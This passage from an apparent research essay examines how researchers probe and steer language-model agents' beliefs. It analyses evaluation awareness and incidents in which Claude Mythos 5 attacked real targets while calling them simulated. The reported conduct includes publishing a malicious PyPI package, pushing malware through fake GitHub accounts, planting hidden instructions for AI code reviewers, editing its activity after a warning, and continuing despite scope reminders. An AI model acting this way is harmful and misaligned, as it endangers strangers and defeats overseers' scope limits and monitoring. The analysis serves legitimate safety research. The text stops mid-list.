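More recent evidence is mixed too. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) contrasts the Othello results with a 2025 study in which networks trained on planetary orbits failed to recover Newton's laws. In *World Agent* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to keep a simulated world running by tracking events and their consequences. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed pre-built structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), agents on long spatial tasks tended to lose track of the state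 before their actions began to fail, and asking them about their uncertainty did not reveal some of their errors.

These findings are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The networks trained on shortest paths planned well only when nothing disturbed their routes, so they lacked the broad competence the theorem assumes.

### From a board game to a real computer

An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible values each, and a short program can calculate the correct board from the list of moves. A company's computer has no such fixed list of variables. Someone building a decoder for file operations would probably include a variable for whether a folder exists, but might not think to include one for whether it is a junction that redirects to another folder. At PocketOS, the crucial variable was what an access token allowed its holder to do, which the company had misjudged.

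Labels are also harder to obtain. In a sealed test environment, researchers can record which files exist by checking the disk after every command, but they can't check in the same way whether an owner would have agreed to a deletion or what a user meant by "clean up".

The third difference is where the information is stored. Othello-GPT receives only moves, so it has to work out the board internally. An agent can print a list of files and reread it when needed, so it doesn't have to keep every file in its activations. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the parts of an agent's world model as spread across prompts, model weights, databases, tools and the code that controls the agent. A decoder that reads activations just before a delete command may find nothing about the backup because the agent hasn't looked at that part of its prompt. If the activations do contain the information,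 the decoder may only recover what is in the file list, which a program could read with less compute.

In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that current interpretability methods rely on assumptions that often fail for agents. The methods are designed for cases where a few parts of the network are responsible for a behaviour, but an agent's decision may depend on many parts and many earlier steps. These methods compare runs that differ in one respect, but an agent's input changes with every action. They also examine only the network, although a website or file can change independently of it.

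The researchers illustrate this with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that was supposed to choose actions from a list while browsing live websites. About a third of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. Often it tried to use something that fitted its plan but didn't exist, such as a search box. A linear probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote the first token of its action, so the model seemed to be likely to make the error before it began writing, perhaps because of earlier steps.

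Finding the parts of the network responsible was much harder. In the best of many attempts, adjusting selected components corrected only 8.9 percent of the errors. Steering with a probe's weights corrected 85 percent, but it also turned 7 percent of valid actions into errors. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the format of the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the same steering corrected only 58 percent, because the probe had partly learned the format. This problem did not arise with Othello-GPT's probes, because every game uses the same 60 symbols.

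One way around these obstacles is to keep the world model outside the network. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), a separate program tracks where objects might be in a simulated household. If a cup is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards and the agent finds the first one empty, the program lowers that cupboard's probability to zero and raises each of the others from 25 to 33 percent. The agent can query the program for the cup's location and receive a ranked list. People can read the same list, but the network may still act on a belief that differs from the program's calculations. The program treats only the locations of objects as uncertain, so a similar program for files would miss a redirected folder unless its designers had included that possibility.

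## Whether the belief drives the action

A belief that researchers can read from an agent's activations may not influence what the agent does. A model may compute that a database is live and still choose its command based on the user's wording or a habit from training. A probe gives the same reading whether or not the belief influenced the command.

Whether a belief drives the action matters for any detector that compares decoded beliefs with the facts. If an agent correctly represents a database as live but deletes it anyway, the detector finds no mismatch and lets the deletion through. If the agent has a false belief that plays no part in its choice, the detector interrupts it even though correcting the belief wouldn't change the action. To find out which beliefs affect an action, researchers have to intervene and see whether the action changes.

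### Editing evidence, text or activations

One way to test whether a belief drives an action is to edit the evidence for it in a recorded transcript and resample. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65 percent of runs after reading a file about surveillance. When the researchers replaced the surveillance content with mundane text, the rate fell to 0. The surveillance content therefore caused the whistleblowing, but the edit doesn't show which belief was responsible. The model may have concluded that the surveillance was illegal, that people were in danger, or that someone had planted the file as a test. Narrower edits can separate such beliefs. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 evidence about ownership in some reruns and about permission in others.

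Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning while leaving the evidence unchanged, for example by deleting the sentence "this is the test copy". If the next command changes, the sentence mattered. If the command stays the same, the belief may still affect it without appearing in the text. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. Type hints were still more common in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other, and probes of the models' activations could still partly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A researcher relying on the text alone would have wrongly concluded that recognising a test made no difference.

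Steering the activations can reach beliefs that the model never writes down. The usual method adds a direction v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and v often comes from a probe or from the average difference between two sets of examples. However, v may also affect other things the model represents. Researchers can compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length to see how much comes from disturbing the network at all.

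### The belief-action gap

In their grid game, Okcu and colleagues combined all of these approaches except evidence edits. The model, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 39 open cells. At every step, its input shows the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, totaling 3,194 steps.

To judge whether a move fits a belief, they also needed an estimate of what the agent values. They assumed that the agent usually moves to the state it values most:

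P(a | s) ∝ exp(g(s′))

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and g(s′) is its value to the agent. Inverse reinforcement learning fitted g to make the agent's actual moves as probable as possible. The agent's belief, a probability for each of the 142 possible states, came from probes for its position, the key and the door.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s, and let E be the average over states according to the estimated belief. If the agent chooses a, and max picks the best available action a′, then

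R = max E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max Q(s, a′)] − max E[Q(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value lost because the agent did not choose the best action under its own estimated belief. I is the value of perfect state information, or how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. Their sum is the expected regret, the average shortfall compared with taking the best action in each possible state.

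Suppose an agent thinks it is in corridor A with a probability of 70 percent and in corridor B with a probability of 30 percent:

| Move | Value in A | Value in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

The agent moves right, although moving up would have been better under its belief, so R = 7.6 − 5.2 = 2.4. If it knew which corridor it was in, it would go up in A and right in B, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. So I = 9.4 − 7.6 = 1.8, and the expected regret is R + I = 4.2. A perfect check of its position would be worth up to 1.8 to an agent that acted on the result, but checking wouldn't remove R.

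The same formulas distinguish two of the causes of a deleted database. If deleting a test copy gains 1 and deleting a live database loses 1,000, an agent that sees live orders, lowers its probability of a test copy to 0.53, and deletes the database anyway has an R of about 469. An agent that is 99.99 percent sure the database is a test copy has an R of 0 and an I of only 0.1, even if the database is live. A low R means only that the action fits the estimated belief and values, either of which may be wrong, so it doesn't show that the action is safe.

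### Effects of reasoning on the gap

Okcu and colleagues calculated R and I both for a move they forced before the model could reason and for the move it made after reasoning. The table includes separate averages for the 762 steps in states that the probes had not seen in training:

| | All steps, before reasoning | All steps, after reasoning | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
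| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

They conclude that reasoning can make moves more consistent with the decoded belief without making that belief more precise. The decoded belief became less precise after reasoning. In new states, the probes' accuracy for the key fell from 100 to 89.5 percent. The most probable position was within one cell of the true one 95.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 percent afterwards.

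A vaguer belief could produce much of this pattern by itself. If the decoded belief in the corridor example were 50–50, both moves would have an expected value of 6. R would fall from 2.4 to 0 and I would rise from 1.8 to 3, even though the agent made the same move. As with the maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded, the extra uncertainty may also come from the probe rather than the agent, since the whole grid is still in the prompt.

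The estimated values predicted 29 percent of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A move that the values fail to predict tends to look like a mistake, so the better fit after reasoning could lower R even if the agent used its beliefs no better than before.

The three cases where the model walked into a wall it had correctly reported are more direct evidence that a model can fail to act on a belief. But they come from a set of 13 decisions that the researchers chose mainly to study failures, so they don't show how often this happens. The model may also have noticed the walls only when asked about them.

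### When the agent settles on a move

The forced choices described earlier also show the commitment point, which is the earliest point in the reasoning after which the most probable move no longer changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point is 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. When the agent announces a move in the text, the commitment point comes a median of 523 tokens before the announcement.

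The model settles on a move gradually. The average probability of its eventual move rises from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and its preferred move changes six times on average before the commitment point. Even when the eventual move has a probability above 0.9, the model still has a 9 percent chance of switching away from it later. A monitor therefore can't confirm during a live run that the commitment point has passed, and researchers can locate it only once the reasoning is complete.

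Corrected beliefs explain few of the changes in the model's preferred move. At each stage, Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its surroundings, the key and the door. Of 682 changes, only 14 coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. However, the questions didn't cover the route to the goal. The model can correctly identify every adjacent wall and still miscalculate the route, and its preferred move may have changed as it worked the route out.

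### Edits in the grid game

To test how much the reasoning text influences the model's choice of move, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. In 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that went with the added reasoning, and 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally chosen for the grid in the prompt.

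Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. When the researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5 percent of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

Written reasoning can thus outweigh facts visible in the prompt. An agent that writes "this is the test copy" early in a run might keep relying on that sentence after reading evidence against it. But the sentence added in this experiment recommended a move, so the model may simply have followed the recommendation. A sentence such as "the cell to the right is a wall" would have better tested whether a belief drives the action.

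Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where they could estimate fairly accurately how decided the model was (a rank correlation of 0.77). Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in 21 percent of cases. Unlike the edits to individual squares in Othello-GPT, these edits targeted the choice of move rather than a belief about the grid.

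Activation edits have worked better on other models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool or answer without one. They calculated a steering direction from activations just before the reasoning began and applied it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the highest strengths, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the edit pushed the model toward or away from calling a tool. An unrelated direction of similar size reversed none.

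The reasoning often changed to justify the new decision. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons that it should set the volume to 100. A reader might conclude that the model had misunderstood the tool, when the cause was steering that pushed it towards making a tool call.

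Esakkiraja and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token and needs a different steering technique. The grid game used the same model, so the weak results there may reflect the model's design, or the choice to intervene late and at only a few tokens. Okcu and colleagues say their edits don't show that the information is unused.

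The grid game also leaves out much of what makes real agents fail. It has a single layout, every move has a predictable effect, and the agent can see everything. The study can therefore show an agent failing to use what it sees, but not an agent failing because it lacks a crucial fact, which is usually why an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy.

### Steering evaluation awareness

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered evaluation awareness more directly in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They trained probes on passages in which three open-weight models did or didn't remark on being tested. They then added each probe's direction to the model's weights, or subtracted it, which shifts the activations whenever the model runs.

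To measure the effect on conduct, they gave the models 150 harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had one version with a real institution and one with an obviously invented name. The table shows how often the models mentioned being tested on a separate set of prompts, and how often they made the harmful tool call:

| Model and steering | Mentioned a test | Harmful call, real name | Harmful call, invented name |
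|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, unsteered | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| Less awareness | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| More awareness | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, unsteered | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Less awareness | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| More awareness | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, unsteered | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Less awareness | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| More awareness | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

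Steering towards awareness of being tested made QwQ and the DeepSeek model more willing to do harm, while steering away from it made Qwen3 about twice as willing. Steering clearly changed the models' behavior, but there is no general rule that models behave better when they suspect a test.

The edits also changed more than one belief. QwQ treated a scenario as hypothetical in 32 percent of cases without steering, 7 percent when steered away from awareness and 71 percent when steered towards it. The results are consistent with QwQ being influenced more by the belief that nothing real is at stake, and Qwen3 more by the belief that someone is judging its conduct, but this is unconfirmed because the edits changed both beliefs together.

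In tests of Claude and other frontier models, suppressing awareness of being tested has mostly made behaviour worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increases covert misbehaviour and injecting it reduces it. For Claude Opus 4.6, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but it saw only modest effects on behaviour, as one would expect if the belief were easy to detect but had little influence.

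Other work has found small effects in open-weight models too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted remarks about being tested into models' reasoning or removed them from it. The models' answers changed little, if at all. Because these edits changed only the written reasoning, the study could have missed a belief that the models didn't write down.

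### What else steering may change

The directions researchers use don't always represent evaluation awareness alone. Hobbhahn writes that one of the features suppressed in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments was labelled "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But a model may also use such a feature to recognise a scam or a malicious instruction, so suppressing it could lead to harm without changing any belief about being tested. Anthropic raises a similar possibility for Opus 4.6, which may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. If so, it would presumably do the same in real use, and the unsteered results would better predict how it behaves there.

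The effect of steering Kimi K2.5 depended heavily on the direction used. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a direction based on the contrast between fiction and reality changed awareness and harmfulness together. Another direction could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. If awareness alone determined how harmful the model was, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects on harm.

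Steering a model along unrelated directions can also raise its evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering gpt-oss-20b with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A steered model that talks about tests may just be trying harder to work out what its questioner wants.

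Heidari and colleagues also steered four of their models with the directions from their evaluation probes. GPT-5.4 rated the responses on the same scale from 0 to 3, and the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Strong steering can also break a model. Qwen3-32B reacted erratically and returned nothing at some settings. The ratings cover only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether the models would have acted differently.

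Success at reading a belief is poor evidence that it can be steered, and vice versa. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The direction that best steered the model's use of the symbol was no better than guessing at predicting the symbol just before the reasoning began, with a median AUROC of 0.49 across four datasets. In the grid game, by contrast, researchers could read how decided the model was but could barely steer its choice.

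Donnelly and colleagues also compared steering with simply telling the model about its situation. The table shows how often the symbol appeared on harmful requests from HarmBench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

| Condition | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No added statement or steering | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| Told it is in an evaluation | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| Told it is not in an evaluation | 0.0% | 0.1% |
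| Steered towards evaluation | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Steered towards ordinary use | 0.2% | 90.6% |

Telling the model worked better than steering, especially on MMLU, where steering barely weakened the effect of the exam format. More generally, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that current activation steering methods balance intended effects and side effects no better than prompting on either of the two models it tested. But a model may treat a statement in its prompt as an instruction without believing it, which is especially likely here because the training explicitly linked the symbol to evaluations. Changing realistic details of the task, such as the exam format, would test the belief without telling the model what to conclude.

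## False belief or excuse in the Claude Mythos 5 incidents

In two incidents in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems or people while stating that they were simulated. A model can say this because it is mistaken or because saying it lets the model carry on with its task, and the statement alone isn't enough to tell which. To find out which explanation was right, Anthropic and UK AISI questioned copies of the model and edited the evidence in its transcripts. Anthropic also examined the model's activations.

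### The malicious package

The first incident happened during a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company. The prompt told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic reconstructed the run:

1. By action 30, the model finds credentials inside the exercise that also give it access to the real internet.
2. At about action 67, it decides to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, in the hope that the fictional target will install it.
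3. It spends more than 1,300 actions trying to get the package online. Along the way, it tries to use payment credentials and looks for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.
4. At about action 1,400, it publishes the package. Fifteen outside machines install it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that check new packages in isolation.
5. One of these machines leaks credentials, and the model uses them to enter the vendor's live database.
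6. PyPI removes the package within an hour. The session times out at action 1,881, while the model is preparing another one.

The model generally called its environment a simulation. When the vendors' machines installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

On 30 July, Anthropic described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation on 9 September. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on "what Claude said it believed". It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning reading evidence selectively to favour continuing an action already chosen.

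A model that reasons this way isn't necessarily lying, so there are at least three possibilities:

- The evidence misled the model, and it made a sincere mistake.
- The model came to believe in the simulation because that belief allowed it to continue.
- The model registered that the systems were real, or seriously doubted that they were simulated, and used the simulation as an excuse.

### The same evidence in and out of context

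Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. It attributed 72 percent of the outputs to the simulation and did not address whether the remaining 27 percent were real.

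Part of this gap is reasonable. The copies hadn't read that there was no internet access, and they hadn't seen that the exercise began in a network that really was simulated. A model with that background should start out more confident that it is in a simulation, but it should become less confident as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt justifies a 95 percent probability of a simulation. Ten independent outputs, each 1.5 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would reduce this to about 25 percent. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten outputs. They were not independent, because a single assumption, such as that the simulation was very realistic, could explain many of them. But the model never systematically tested that assumption.

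The model's stated belief also changed in a way that the evidence doesn't explain. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. The rate fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

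The model may therefore have been unsure when it chose the plan and confident when it carried it out. In 1877, the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sincerely believes it will arrive safely. The ship sinks, and Clifford blames the shipowner for the deaths because he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had. If Mythos 5 reached its belief in a similar way, the belief could be sincere and still not excuse the attack.

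Summaries of the model's earlier work also seem to have affected its answers. The software summarized the history twice, at about actions 870 and 1,690. Acknowledgements of real-world impact fell to near zero after the first summary. After the second, they rose to about 40 percent, then settled at about 30 percent. The summaries apparently shifted the model's stated belief more than many of the tool results did.

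### Edits that changed statements but not actions

Anthropic then reran the transcript from action 58, when the model was exploring its surroundings, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Anthropic inserted signs that the system was real or simulated, such as genuine or fake certificate details, and let the model take five turns.

At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs whichever evidence it saw. From action 58, it did so in 74 to 89 percent of runs, and the evidence had no clear effect. In one run, the model noted that it might be looking at the real package index and wrote "proceeding regardless".

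One explanation is that the model's belief about the target played no part in its choice. Another is that the model thought the target might be real but considered the chance small, since "might be real" can mean a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. Its answers to a later question somewhat support the second explanation. It acknowledged a possible real-world impact in 17 percent of runs with signs of a real system, 10 percent without added evidence, and 3 percent with signs of a simulation, though the margins of error were wide. But as with Opus 4.7's attack, even a sincere estimate of 10 percent would not have justified risking harm to strangers for a point in an exercise.

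A more direct edit did change the model's actions. Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The line didn't prohibit anything, so the model wasn't simply obeying an instruction. Its actions evidently depended on whether the target was real, once it could no longer dispute the answer.

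This result could mean that the line corrected a sincere mistake or that it removed an excuse. The result does count against complete indifference, because an indifferent model would have had no reason to look for a simulated target.

### Scope reminders and contradictory answers

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message from the user stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without this message, but it stopped in 90 percent of runs when the message was the last thing in the context. The rate fell to 55 percent when one of the model's own turns followed the message, 45 percent with two turns, and 40 percent with three.

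Nothing in those turns had changed the scope, so a model that kept the reminder in mind should have stopped just as often. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been taking it. However, the intervening turns showed the model carrying on as if it had already ignored the reminder, so the experiment may exaggerate how quickly an instruction loses its effect when the model can respond to it straight away. The experiment is also better evidence about how the model follows instructions than about whether it believed it was in a simulation, because the reminder put other systems out of scope whether or not they were real.

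The model's answers suggest that something other than the evidence influenced them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers it thought were private and 13 percent of the others. It also acknowledged harm slightly less often right after a dangerous action (13 percent) than after a harmless one (17 percent). Anthropic considers neither effect large.

The model also sometimes contradicted itself. When it admitted a small chance of real-world harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance of a real target at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

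The question contained no new evidence about the target, only a reason why the earlier answer was inconvenient. A careful reasoner might still lower an estimate after thinking again, but a model that was just correcting random errors should have raised its estimate about as often as it lowered it.

### Signs of unspoken doubt

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model internally represented a different belief from the one it stated, using a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. In 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not suggest this. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the description mentioned a real Stripe checkout page.

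These descriptions can be wrong, and "real" is ambiguous. Describing a checkout page as real might mean that it worked or looked genuine, not that it was on the public internet. Running the same analysis on a model in a true simulation would show how often such descriptions appear when the model isn't interacting with any real systems.

The template lens, which scores single words, gave a similar but weaker result. Words that express uncertainty, such as "perhaps", had elevated scores at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. This could reflect doubt about whether the environment was simulated or about something else, such as whether the model's next step would work.

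Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4 percent), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that such phrases may just describe the text, because the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards.

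Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. They are some evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express, but they don't show that it knew the truth and concealed it. Its reasoning contained no sign that it was aware of being dishonest.

### A model that tested the internet

An internal research model, with capabilities similar to those of Mythos 5, made the same mistake in another exercise but tried harder to avoid it. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it saw was real.

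Security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, so the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It believed neighbouring systems were other competitors' targets, tried to access several and broke into one. It later recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

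The table compares how the two models interpreted their evidence. The research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real, which partly explains why it identified more of the evidence as real in its reasoning.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence judged real when shown on its own | 79% | 66% |
| Evidence called real in the original reasoning | 1% | 31% |
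| Tested whether the internet was real | No systematic tests | Yes |

When Anthropic replayed the period of debate, the research model reached the same wrong conclusion, that the internet was simulated, in 75 percent of runs. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the targets and always looked for simulated ones instead.

The model's decision to stop was less typical. In replays from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten turns carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would still have a 57 percent chance of continuing for 100 turns. That chance would be higher if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

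The model's written reasoning about the situation had a much larger effect. When Anthropic began that reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off in every run. It backed off in 14 percent of runs with a neutral opening and in none with a statement that the environment was simulated. This suggests that the model's belief influenced its conduct, though the inserted conclusion may also have acted as an instruction.

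The research model was also more willing to give up. It always quit soon after losing its target if its instructions let it end the task without penalty. It had no such option in the original run, so it had a reason to find something else it could call a target.

### Why a perfect replica resists evidence

The replica hypothesis is hard to refute because it predicts the same observations as the real internet. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

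new odds of a simulation = old odds × P(observation | simulation) / P(observation | real internet).

Suppose an agent is initially 95 percent sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then sees two independent pieces of evidence, such as a genuine certificate and an email from an outside service. Each would be only a tenth as likely in an ordinary exercise network as on the real internet. The odds of a simulation fall to 19 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.19, or a probability of about 16 percent.

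A perfect replica would produce both observations just as often as the real internet, so each ratio is 1. The odds stay at 19 to 1, and the agent remains 95 percent sure, however many such observations it makes.

The agent can reach this result legitimately only if it thought a perfect replica was likely from the beginning. Copying the whole internet is far harder than building an ordinary exercise, so the replica should start with a low probability. The table gives it 0.1 percent:

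| Explanation | Before | Probability of both observations, relative to the real internet | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 94.9% | 1/100 | 16% |
| Perfect replica | 0.1% | 1 | 2% |
| Real internet | 5% | 1 | 83% |

The evidence makes both the replica and the real internet about 16 times as probable as before. An agent that abandons the ordinary simulation and transfers its whole 95 percent to the replica makes a mistake, because it has switched to an explanation that fits the evidence without considering how plausible that explanation was to begin with.

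The research model made a related mistake in interpreting its test results. It treated a missing storage location and an unusually fast reply as signs of a simulation, and genuine certificates as signs of how faithful the simulation was, so almost any result would have increased its confidence. The anomalies can be evidence of an imperfect simulation, but genuine certificates count against that explanation. A perfect replica would have the genuine certificates, but it would also reproduce the storage location and the normal delays, so the anomalies can't support that explanation either.

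### The attack on a GitHub project

The second Mythos 5 incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills. Seven models made 122 attempts at exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access, unlike in the PyPI incident, so Mythos 5 had less reason to assume that everything it reached was simulated. They had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But AISI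 also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the intended solution was possible.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for projects related to the exercise's theme. The model chose a project whose maintainer had no connection to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change, used fake accounts to press for its approval and tried to get other developers' AI assistants to run its code. After someone warned that the change was malicious, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model as replying, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

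Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. One was the GitHub run, which Anthropic considered about as serious as the PyPI incident. XenoSpectrum writes that, of the other eight, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six and tried to influence AI code reviewers with hidden instructions in five.

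Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That phrase describes how the model treated the maintainer, and it doesn't settle whether the model misreported its own belief. A player who thinks the other characters are part of a game may deceive them and still be honest in saying it is a game. The model called the people it targeted "personas", which would fit that belief.

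### Attacks the model itself called harmful

The experiment with edited summaries by Järviniemi and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The original summaries described real people as "personas" and parts of the environment as a simulation. A model that continues from these summaries takes on those beliefs without seeing the evidence they were based on.

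The researchers therefore made the language neutral before adding clarifications, for example that the model was on the public internet and that the accounts had no firm link to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with up to 50 turns per run. Another model simulated the tool results.

After about four clarifications, copies of Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The copies that resumed the task still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs (12 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

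This is strong evidence that correcting the facts in the model's notes was not enough to stop the model. But the notes also contained its earlier plan, which listed the attack among the next steps, so the plan conflicted with the warnings. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a warning from the user might have worked better than one in the model's own notes.

They suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model could state the right standards when asked but fail to apply them while working. It would then have a correct belief that it didn't use, like the grid-game model that walked into walls it had correctly reported.

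The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, including these:

- The project contains an instruction file for Claude Code, so its maintainer must be an AI planted for the exercise (90 percent of responses). Many human developers use such files.
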